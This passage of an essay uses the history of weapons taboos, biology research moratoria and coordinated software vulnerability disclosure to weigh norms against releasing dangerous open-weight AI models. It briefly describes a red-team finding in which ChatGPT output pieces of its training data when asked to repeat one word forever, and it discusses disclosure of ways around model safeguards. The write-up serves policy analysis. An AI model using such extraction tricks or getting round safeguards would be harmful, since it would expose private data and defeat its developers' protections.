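By the Vietnam War, officials were reluctant even to study the use of nuclear weapons. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, recalled that anyone in the Pentagon who seriously considered it would soon find "his neck in the wringer". In 1965 he described some imaginary designs to planners at the State Department. In one, a nuclear explosion would only propel metal projectiles, so that the target suffered conventional damage. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners rejected them all. Richard Nixon did not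 share this reluctance, but in 1969, after huge protests at home, he cancelled a plan to escalate the war that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. In 1990, when the secretary of defense asked about nuclear options against Iraq, General Colin Powell told him not even to think about them.

In a later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald credits the growth of the taboo partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons and partly to Cold War power politics. The role of power politics, which Dulles had noticed when he complained about Soviet success, shows that a rival with selfish motives can help build a norm.

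### Rival explanations for nuclear restraint

Fear of retaliation is the usual explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. It fits the two superpowers well from the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons could reach the United States. It fits less well for wars against countries that could not reply in kind. The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Supporters of this explanation can answer that China or the Soviet Union might have entered the Vietnam War, and Tannenwald agrees that American officials worried about this.

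The United States may have held back from using the bomb in Korea because it would not have been much use there. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs thought that they had too few bombs to spare, that Korea offered few good targets, and that an indecisive strike would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald notes that officers who wanted to use the bomb tended to find plenty of targets, while those who opposed it found none. A research group working with the army did find many large targets in 1951, but almost no troops had trained for nuclear warfare. She suggests that Truman's distaste for the weapon had slowed the planning. That is plausible, but it makes her theory hard to refute, because she can credit the taboo whether the army was ready to use the bomb and held back or was not ready at all.

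The political scientist T. V. Paul has developed a third explanation, that leaders keep up a tradition of non-use because they would regret the precedent set by breaking it. An American president who used a small bomb to win a small war would make it easier for every other nuclear power to do the same. A leader could worry about this without feeling any revulsion at the bomb. Tannenwald finds little sign of such worries in 1953, though they became more prominent in the 1960s as the bomb spread to more countries. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a recent article on the debate, argues that sorting every motive into rational or moral hides important differences within each group. That seems right, since Truman's conscience and Dulles's worry about the allies both usually count as moral restraint, but only Dulles's worry would have disappeared if the allies had stopped caring.

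### What the public tells pollsters

A taboo should hold even when breaking it would bring a large gain, and a survey can test this. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

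Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a harsher choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. In July 2015, they asked Americans to imagine a ground war that Iran had started and to choose between continuing it, which would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, and bombing an Iranian city. Most preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and according to War on the Rocks this held whether the bombs were nuclear or conventional. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that almost half preferred a nuclear strike that would kill two million, and that 59 percent would approve of it if the president had ordered it. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had not internalized a nuclear taboo.

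In 2024, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 Americans recruited online and varied the number of soldiers at risk (*When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, 2026).

| American soldiers expected to die | Prefer strike killing 100,000 | Prefer strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than a fifth of respondents chose the bomb. Slovic and colleagues also found that people who had first considered only the strike on two million became more willing to use a nuclear weapon of either size once they were also offered a smaller strike. An AI developer could similarly make a risky release seem more acceptable by comparing it with a rival's worse one. Still, a majority preferred the ground war in most versions, and support for the larger strike never reached its 2015 level.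 The samples differ too much to show whether opinion has shifted.

Foreigners may be more forgiving of nuclear use than American officials have assumed. Schwartz (2024) surveyed people in the United States and India, and he explains in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent supported nuclear use. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the strike than when their own did. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons. Other results suggest a stronger taboo. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russian opinion on nuclear strikes against NATO countries stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, despite the Russian government's threats. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at UMass Amherst, thinks the threats may even be strengthening the American public's desire for nuclear norms.

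Tannenwald's evidence concerns leaders and the surveys mostly concern voters, so the surveys do not directly refute her. But leaders like Dulles held back because of what they thought the public would say. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which British parliamentarians and British and American government employees became more willing to endorse first use against a non-nuclear enemy when the public supported it. Restraint based on expected disapproval lasts only as long as people expect that disapproval. An AI developer who believes that every colleague would despise a reckless release might feel much freer to make one after a poll showed that many would not.

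### Syria and Aum Shinrikyo

In August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. The civil war had already killed over 100,000, but Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that it was gas that moved the United States toward action. President Barack Obama threatened air strikes and then accepted a deal, brokered with Russia, under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile. That autumn Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack had reinforced the taboo because it caused an outcry and both sides in the war denied responsibility.

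This now looks too hopeful. Syrian government forces went on to drop chlorine, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase in response, and bombed Syria again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad denied the attacks and stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. He lost much of his arsenal and some aircraft, but he could evidently bear those losses. His denials suggest that he recognized the norm, but it did not protect the people his forces gassed.

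Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious movement with trained scientists among its members, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The group's leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing people could benefit the victims' souls, and his followers cared about his opinion, not the world's disgust with gas. Technical failures saved more lives than the taboo did. The sarin was impure, and the attackers spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. The group's earlier attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin had failed. Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

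### Would an AI taboo have the same supports?

The three weapons taboos had different things going for them, and the release of an open-weight model shares only some of these.

| Feature | Chemical | Biological | Nuclear | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, shocking harm | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Hard to trace to a release |
| Clear line | Yes, apart from common chemicals | Blurred by defensive research | Yes | Clear for publishing, unclear for danger |
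| Few capable actors | No | No | Yes | Few can train, many can modify |
| Verification | Inspectors | None | Use is unmistakable | Publication is visible, testing is not |
| Low everyday usefulness | Yes for nerve agents, no for chlorine | Yes for weapons, no for the research | Yes | No |

Campaigners against chemical and nuclear weapons could point to veterans blinded by gas and to Hiroshima. If someone used a downloaded model to help make a pathogen, the public would see the disease but not the model's part in it, and investigators might never learn which model had helped. The interwar fear of gas suggests that people can come to loathe a weapon for what it might do, although people at that time had already lived through a war in which gas was used.

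The hardest part is probably deciding what the rule should forbid. "Never publish a model's weights" is as simple as Hughes's ban on gas, and anyone can see when a developer breaks it. But it would also forbid the release of thousands of harmless models, and few developers would accept it. "Never publish a dangerous model" is more reasonable, but somebody has to measure the danger, and the developer can always dispute the measurement. A rule against releasing a large model without published safety tests would be clear and modest, but people rarely feel much revulsion at a missing test report.

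A clear prohibition also shields conduct that falls just outside it from criticism. During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials said they could match the damage of nuclear weapons with conventional ones, without the moral downside. Tannenwald calls this a permissive effect of the taboo. A stigma only on releasing open weights could likewise make barely monitored access to the same model look respectable.

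Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear norm needs the support of only nine governments. Similarly, few organizations can afford to train the most capable AI models, which is the best argument for trying to build a norm among them. But once one of them publishes a model, a huge number of people can alter it. Aum had to make its own sarin and made it badly, whereas a group that downloads a model gets a perfect copy and needs little of the skill that went into training it.

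A public model release is easier to verify than a secret weapons programme, such as the one the Soviet Union hid for almost two decades, because people have to be able to find a model to use it. However, outsiders can't see whether the laboratory tested the model properly or who is behind an anonymous account. Stigma could also push releases onto private channels, which would be a gain because fewer people would get the model, unless those people are the most likely to misuse it.

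The clearest objection to the analogy is that open models are useful to many more people. Price and Tannenwald deny that gas became taboo because it was useless, and they note that armed forces often judged it favourably, but hardly anyone outside the armed forces had a use for it. Students, companies and researchers use open models every day and would notice if they were gone. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar difficulty by looking at purpose, so it allows chlorine for water treatment but not as a weapon, whereas a developer who publishes a model can't control what people use it for once they download it.

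The taboos are strongest against people who use a weapon, while a developer who publishes a model has usually attacked nobody and may sincerely want to help. The closer parallel is the rule in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention against transferring biological weapons to others. But most people are less horrified by a supplier than by an attacker, especially if the supplier gave the same product to many people with legitimate uses for it.

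Scholars have applied the weapons analogy mainly to military AI. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew hope from the way norms and small communities of experts helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which had once looked inevitable. Rosert and Sauer (2021), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, supported a ban on autonomous weapons but warned campaigners against copying earlier disarmament campaigns too closely. They argued that autonomy, unlike a land mine, is not an object people can picture but a function that many different weapons can have. The same objection applies to open-weight models, because people cannot tell by looking at a model file whether it could help somebody make a pathogen.

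## Research moratoria in biology

The weapons taboos mostly restrain governments at war. Biologists have also tried to stop one another from doing research that its researchers thought useful or exciting, and those researchers were in a position closer to that of an AI developer with a new model. These efforts succeeded in 1974 but failed in 2018, and since 2024 biologists have been trying to rule out an experiment that nobody can do yet.

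### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other laboratories had found an easier way to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and the worry extended beyond Berg's experiment.

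In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. Time's *Doomsday* explains that one type used DNA from animal tumour viruses and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the recombinant DNA technique and had as much to lose from a halt as anyone.

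Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Full compliance is still plausible, because few laboratories could do the experiments, the people in them knew each other, publishing a forbidden result would have revealed the breach, and the moratorium lasted only seven months.

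The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, where some 150 scientists met with a few lawyers and a group of journalists. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, now wanted to drop the restrictions. The lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable if somebody fell ill, which seems to have made them take the risks more seriously. Most participants agreed that work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, but that the most dangerous experiments should still be deferred.

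The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its NIH money. After Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval, he gave up his post as division head and the NIH took away some of his grants. A funder can thus turn a profession's vague and uneven disapproval into a definite loss.

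Private companies took no NIH money and could ignore the guidelines, though most said they would follow them. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its materials to a British military laboratory, because the rules required the highest level of containment. Genentech, a young company, succeeded first with a gene it had built from chemicals, which those rules did not cover. The guidelines had even less influence on the Soviet Union, which was setting up Biopreparat at about the time of Berg's letter and later used genetic engineering on pathogens in secret.

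The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, since years of work had produced no sign of the feared diseases. Distillations reports that Berg was already unsure in a 1977 television interview, where he said that calling for the halt had been right in the circumstances but that he could not say whether he would do so again. The loosening makes it hard to call Asilomar a lasting taboo. But scientists could expect the restrictions to end if the danger turned out to be small, which probably helps explain why so many complied.

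### Who decided at Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Science for the People, a group of left-wing researchers, wanted laboratory workers and the public to have a say. *Reconsidering Asilomar*, a retrospective published in The Scientist 25 years later, describes an "elite group" that hoped to let the science proceed without undue risk. Critics objected that the organizers had decided in advance that the work should continue, and that by showing they could police themselves, they made it easier to fend off legislation. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none.

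The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference also kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Both omissions look worse now than they did then, given that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons at the time and a scientist in China announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

Berg replied that the participants had less than four days and could agree on containment, but would never have agreed on the ethics of altering people. Journalists were free to report the arguments, and the public did get involved. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a nun, to review it. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules.

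This is a good defence of the meeting's narrow agenda, but it justifies the narrow guest list less well. The Cambridge board suggests that lay people could have followed the argument, and including them might have made the result easier to defend. However, the closed meeting had an advantage in restraining scientists, because the people who wrote the rules were those whose good opinion other molecular biologists wanted.

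### He Jiankui

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. Any children they have could inherit the changes.

Scientists had discouraged this for years, but their advice varied. In 2015 a UNESCO committee called for a moratorium on such editing, warning that it would endanger the equal dignity of human beings and "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). An international summit that year called it irresponsible to proceed without evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. In 2017 the American national academies said that trials might be acceptable under strict conditions, for serious diseases with no reasonable alternative. He Jiankui took this as encouragement, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father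 from passing HIV to his children. In 2003 a Chinese ministry had forbidden implanting edited embryos, but its guidance carried no criminal penalty.

Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans. Matthew Porteus of Stanford told him in early 2018 that he was being reckless. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy that April, objected, and asked not to be told more. Neither man went public or told the Chinese authorities, and there was no obvious body to report him to. Because the disapproval he heard was private and came from people who took no further action, it gave him little warning of the reaction that followed.

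Condemnation of He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment was close to unanimous. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling it crazy. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter 44 years earlier, chaired the Hong Kong summit where He Jiankui spoke, and called the episode a failure of self-regulation by scientists. He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also found that he had forged ethical approval. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

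Unlike Zarqawi, whose followers loved what his critics hated, He Jiankui wanted the approval of the scientists who condemned him. He had hired an American publicist, recorded videos for the announcement and submitted a paper to a leading journal. The threat to his reputation should have deterred him easily, but it failed because he misjudged it. Louder and earlier condemnation might well have stopped him.

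No other scientist is known to have produced a gene-edited baby since He Jiankui, but it is hard to tell whether his disgrace or his prison sentence did more to deter them, because others learned of both at about the same time. The case of Denis Rebrikov, a Russian geneticist, partly separates the two. In 2019, despite the widespread condemnation of He Jiankui, Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos too, but would wait for official permission. The Russian health ministry said it was too early, and he does not appear to have gone ahead. The law seems to have restrained Rebrikov more than the prospect of disgrace did.

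He Jiankui's later career supports the same conclusion. He left prison in 2022, opened a laboratory in Beijing, took a post at a private university in Wuhan in 2023 and built a large social media following by boasting about his past. Some institutions withdrew invitations, but his peers had few other ways left to punish him. At first he had cared mostly about his colleagues' opinion, but their contempt left him with an audience that enjoyed the scandal. A lifelong ban from work in reproductive medicine probably restrains him more than anything scientists could now say.

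Law also has limits. Qiu (2026) argues in *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* that regulation alone won't fix the conditions behind the country's "Wild East" reputation. The technique also keeps improving. In June 2026, researchers reported editing human embryos with a newer method that may make it possible to engineer embryos, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). As the method gets safer, people who object to it on the grounds that it is too dangerous will need another argument.

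### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life uses only one form of most of them. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA is made of right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In isolation it would work like an ordinary bacterium, but immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria might fail to recognize it, because they mostly recognize molecules by their shape.

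Scientists at first saw mirror life simply as an attractive project. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a February 2019 meeting where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold ideas that the US National Science Foundation might fund, and settled on mirror bacteria. That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who worked on them, told Zimmer (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, took his worries about the idea to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and a large group of scientists began to study the risk.

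Most of Adamala, Agashe and their colleagues doubted at first that mirror bacteria posed much of a risk. But in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. Built-in safeguards could fail, or someone else could remove them once the bacteria existed. The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms or make a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and that funders refuse to support attempts to create the organisms. It asked for no new restrictions on making smaller mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

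Adamala and co-author John Glass started working on a mirror cell around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* they describe how excited they were and why they changed their minds. Their early work and enthusiasm make them hard to dismiss as outsiders who dislike the technology. They also have an advantage over the defectors who spoke against ISIS, because they still work in the field, building ordinary synthetic cells.

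Laboratories seem to have listened, as no research group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). Several American funders have said they won't pay for such work, and Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal in November 2025. But Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse (Ireland, *Danger in the mirror*, 2026). A 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar produced a statement against creating mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, yet by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed because he thought a promise not to aim at mirror life was "a simple ask".

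Scientists who promise not to create mirror life give up very little today, because RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) puts its creation perhaps ten to thirty years away. A better test of their restraint is the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It could speed up the search for new drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. Some scientists regard it as a red line, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).

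Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016. Zhu (2025) agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms, and has joined more than a dozen researchers in a voluntary pledge not to. He objects to early limits on basic research because he thinks the benefits are close and the danger is remote. His group needed nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different components. He would reconsider the rules when somebody first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts.

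Others doubt the danger itself. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, said that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well. Zhu may be right about the timetable, but he overlooks a drawback of waiting. By the time of his checkpoint, more researchers will have built careers and companies on mirror biology and will have more to lose from a ban.

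American funders have little influence over a laboratory in Hangzhou, so any agreement has to include Chinese scientists. Several contributed to the *Science* warning, and several more belong to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Mirror Life Policy Working Group, which is drafting recommendations for governments. The group does not list Zhu as a member. It may agree far more easily on mirror bacteria than on his ribosome.

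### The same conditions in AI development

Berg could reach most of the relevant scientists with one letter. The same is nearly true of mirror life, because very few laboratories were ever interested in it. It was never true of embryo editing, where the tools are cheap, many fertility clinics could learn to use them, and the norm failed. In AI, one letter could reach every company that trains the most capable models, but not everyone who can modify a model after its release.

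Biologists also depend on grants and on journals that can reject their papers. He Jiankui used his own business interests to avoid relying on grants, but he still needed a journal to accept his work. University AI researchers are in much the same position as biologists, but a company that is funded by customers and investors and announces its models on its own website needs neither grants nor journals. Its investors could attach conditions to their money, as the NIH did, but unlike the NIH, they stand to profit from a model's release.

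The biologists who led these efforts held back their own research. Berg put off an experiment he had planned, and Adamala and Glass abandoned a project they had looked forward to for years. The closest equivalent in AI would be a respected laboratory that built a valuable model but neither published it nor sold access to it. Other developers know that a company gives up much less when it keeps a model's weights private but charges people to use it.

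The narrow prohibitions were easier to accept because Berg's colleagues could continue most of their work and mirror chemists can still make drugs. It helps even more that nobody can make a mirror bacterium by accident. Evolution cannot turn an ordinary cell into one, and a laboratory would need years of deliberate work to make one, so scientists can follow the rule by not trying. By contrast, a developer who trains a model to be better at biology in general may unintentionally make it better at helping people make pathogens. To follow a similar rule, the developer would have to test for the danger and then shelve a finished model it had already paid for.

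## Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately and publishes the details after an agreed time. Most people who look for such flaws have come to accept this delay, even though they often don't need the grants and journal space that biologists risked losing if they defied their colleagues. Many also work under false names, and a good number dislike authority on principle. In these respects they are more like the uploaders of open-weight models than like Berg's colleagues.

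### The quarrel over full disclosure

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the maker never intended, such as read other people's files. In the early 1990s, someone who found one could report it to the CERT Coordination Center, which the US Defense Department had set up at Carnegie Mellon University after a self-copying program crippled thousands of computers in 1988. CERT told the maker and kept the vulnerability secret until there was a fix. Because customers didn't know about the problem, the maker could take months to fix it or do nothing.

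In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people could post full details of software flaws. Supporters of full disclosure argued that criminals already knew about many of the flaws, and that software makers fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them. L0pht, a group of Boston hackers, mocked Microsoft for dismissing a flaw as theoretical and wrote programs to show that such flaws were real. Software makers replied that publishing the details helped criminals. In 2001, after the Code Red worm spread through a flaw that researchers had publicized a month earlier, Scott Culp of Microsoft condemned full disclosure as "information anarchy".

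Both sides had a point, and hackers proposed much of the compromise. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave a software maker five working days to answer a report, and longer to fix the flaw if it kept in touch with the researcher. That October CERT announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after the first report, even if the maker had no fix. In 2002 Chris Wysopal, a member of L0pht, and Steve Christey proposed a common procedure to the Internet Engineering Task Force, but it declined to take up the proposal.

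Software makers called this waiting "responsible disclosure", which implied that researchers who didn't wait were irresponsible. Many researchers resented the label. In 2010 Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated", which removed the accusation, though the company still asked researchers for much the same behaviour.

### Ninety days

In 2014 Google formed Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in any company's software. The team gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft publicly complained that this felt like a "gotcha", and Google soon allowed a grace period of up to 14 days for makers whose fixes were nearly ready.

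Later changes mostly gave users more time. From 2020, Project Zero waited the full 90 days to publish details even if a fix came early, partly to encourage more thorough patches (Security Magazine). In 2021 it added 30 days so that businesses could install a patch before the details became public (ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*). Under the present rule, set out in an FAQ that the team keeps up to date (Google Project Zero, 2019), it publishes the details of a flaw 30 days after the fix if the flaw is fixed within 90 days, and at the 90-day deadline if it is not.

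Since July 2025 the team has also announced its reports of flaws within about a week of making them. The announcements name the maker, the product and the deadline but do not describe the flaw (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's public *Reporting Transparency* page shows, for example, that Apple received a report about macOS on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

International standards came after practice. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) describes how a software maker should investigate and fix a flaw, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) describes how it should receive reports and publish advice. Neither imposes a single deadline. Companies also began to pay people who reported flaws. Netscape offered such a reward, called a bug bounty, in 1995, but the practice spread slowly. In 2009 three well-known researchers declared that they would no longer give bugs away. Google started paying for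 flaws in its browser in 2010, and Microsoft began paying in 2013 after long resistance.

### One disclosure, day by day

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates a website's name into a computer's numerical address. An attacker could use the flaw to send people who typed their bank's address to a fake site. Many companies' products had the same flaw, so the companies all had to release a fix at the same time.

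| Day | Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 March | Kaminsky and fifteen other experts meet at Microsoft to plan a joint fix |
| 99 | 8 July | Makers release patches together. Kaminsky announces the flaw, withholds the details and asks others not to speculate |
| 112 | 21 July | Thomas Dullien, a researcher, publishes a good guess. Matasano, a security firm, confirms it on its blog, then deletes the post |
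| 114 | 23 July | Other researchers publish working attack code |
| 128 | 6 August | Kaminsky gives his talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas |

Engineers from rival companies kept the flaw secret for 99 days, although any of them could have become famous by leaking it. The details stayed private for only 13 days after the patches were released, because skilled people then knew roughly where to look. Matasano's Thomas Ptacek, whom Kaminsky had briefed in confidence, apologized publicly. Kaminsky still received credit for the discovery and spoke to a packed hall.

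### Why researchers accepted the wait

A researcher loses little by waiting for a patch before publishing. The software's maker usually credits the researcher when it releases the patch, and may also pay a bounty. A researcher who worries that someone else will claim the discovery can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full report. The hash doesn't reveal the report's contents, but the researcher can use it later to prove that the report existed when the hash was published.

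The deadline made waiting acceptable to people who distrusted companies, because a software maker that ignored a report would be exposed. Coordinated disclosure therefore threatens the maker's reputation at least as much as the finder's. Researchers who publish without warning can expect criticism, but much less if they can show that the maker failed to act on their report.

Legal threats also eased, though slowly. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn after he described a flaw in its equipment at Black Hat, where much of the audience saw him as a hero. Many companies now promise not to sue people who follow their reporting rules, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge researchers who test security in good faith. Users also benefited, because companies usually patched reported flaws.

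The norm does little to restrain people who want neither credit nor a patch. Brokers buy flaws in secret and sell them to governments, often for far more than a bounty, and a flaw is valuable only as long as the software's maker doesn't know about it.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested whether publishing a flaw speeds up its patch, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source vendors. However, the study measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline only threatens it. Flaws that become public early may also differ from the rest in ways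 the records don't capture.

Project Zero's own figures are more directly relevant but have no comparison group. By the time of the 2020 change, according to Google's announcement in Security Magazine, makers were meeting the 90-day deadline for 97.7 percent of the flaws Project Zero reported. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Makers may have been getting faster anyway, but the deadline very likely had some effect.

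### Flaws in models

This system can handle some AI-related flaws without any change. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) examines the software used to open model files and reports six previously unknown flaws that would let a malicious model run an attacker's code. Some of them received entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The software's makers can patch such flaws like any others.

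Coordinated disclosure can also work for a flaw in a model itself, if one company controls the model. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues discovered that ChatGPT would output pieces of its training data if a user asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published their findings on 28 November, 90 days later.

A trick that works on one model often works on others, though, and the finder may not know whom to tell. Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect outside researchers from legal threats, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested the same year that developers adapt disclosure programmes to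 cover ways around a model's safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic promised recommendations on disclosure and suggested that an independent body might eventually coordinate large security projects, but it was referring to flaws that AI finds in ordinary software.

None of these proposals does much about published weights, which nobody can recall. A developer can release a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. There may also be no mistake to correct if the danger is that the model is good at something harmful.

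The incentives differ as well. Kaminsky lost nothing by waiting until August, whereas a laboratory that holds back a model may lose users and its place in the rankings to a competitor. A researcher can use a hash to prove later that they found a flaw first, but a hash would not help a laboratory win back its users.

Delay can still help if somebody uses the time to make the model less dangerous to everyone else. In computer security, defenders can patch the software that the model would help people attack, whereas they couldn't fix weaknesses in the human immune system within 90 days. Security is therefore about the most favourable area in which to try the idea on AI, and Anthropic tried it there in 2026.

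### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic found that its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On 7 April 2026, the company announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

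Developers had tried staged release before, beginning with a text generator in 2019, but Project Glasswing gave its chosen recipients the specific task of finding software flaws before others got similar tools. By 22 May they had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws the model had rated serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were both real and serious.

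Fixing them went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected more patches before the usual 90 days ran out. But the maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The disclosure norm had developed to make lazy companies hurry, but it was now being applied to people who were already working as fast as they could.

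On 2 June the company extended the project to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The launch came 63 days after the April announcement, so even flaws that Anthropic had reported on the day of the announcement were still within the 90-day window. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the safeguards, rather than further delay, to protect software that had not yet been patched.

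### What the delay achieved

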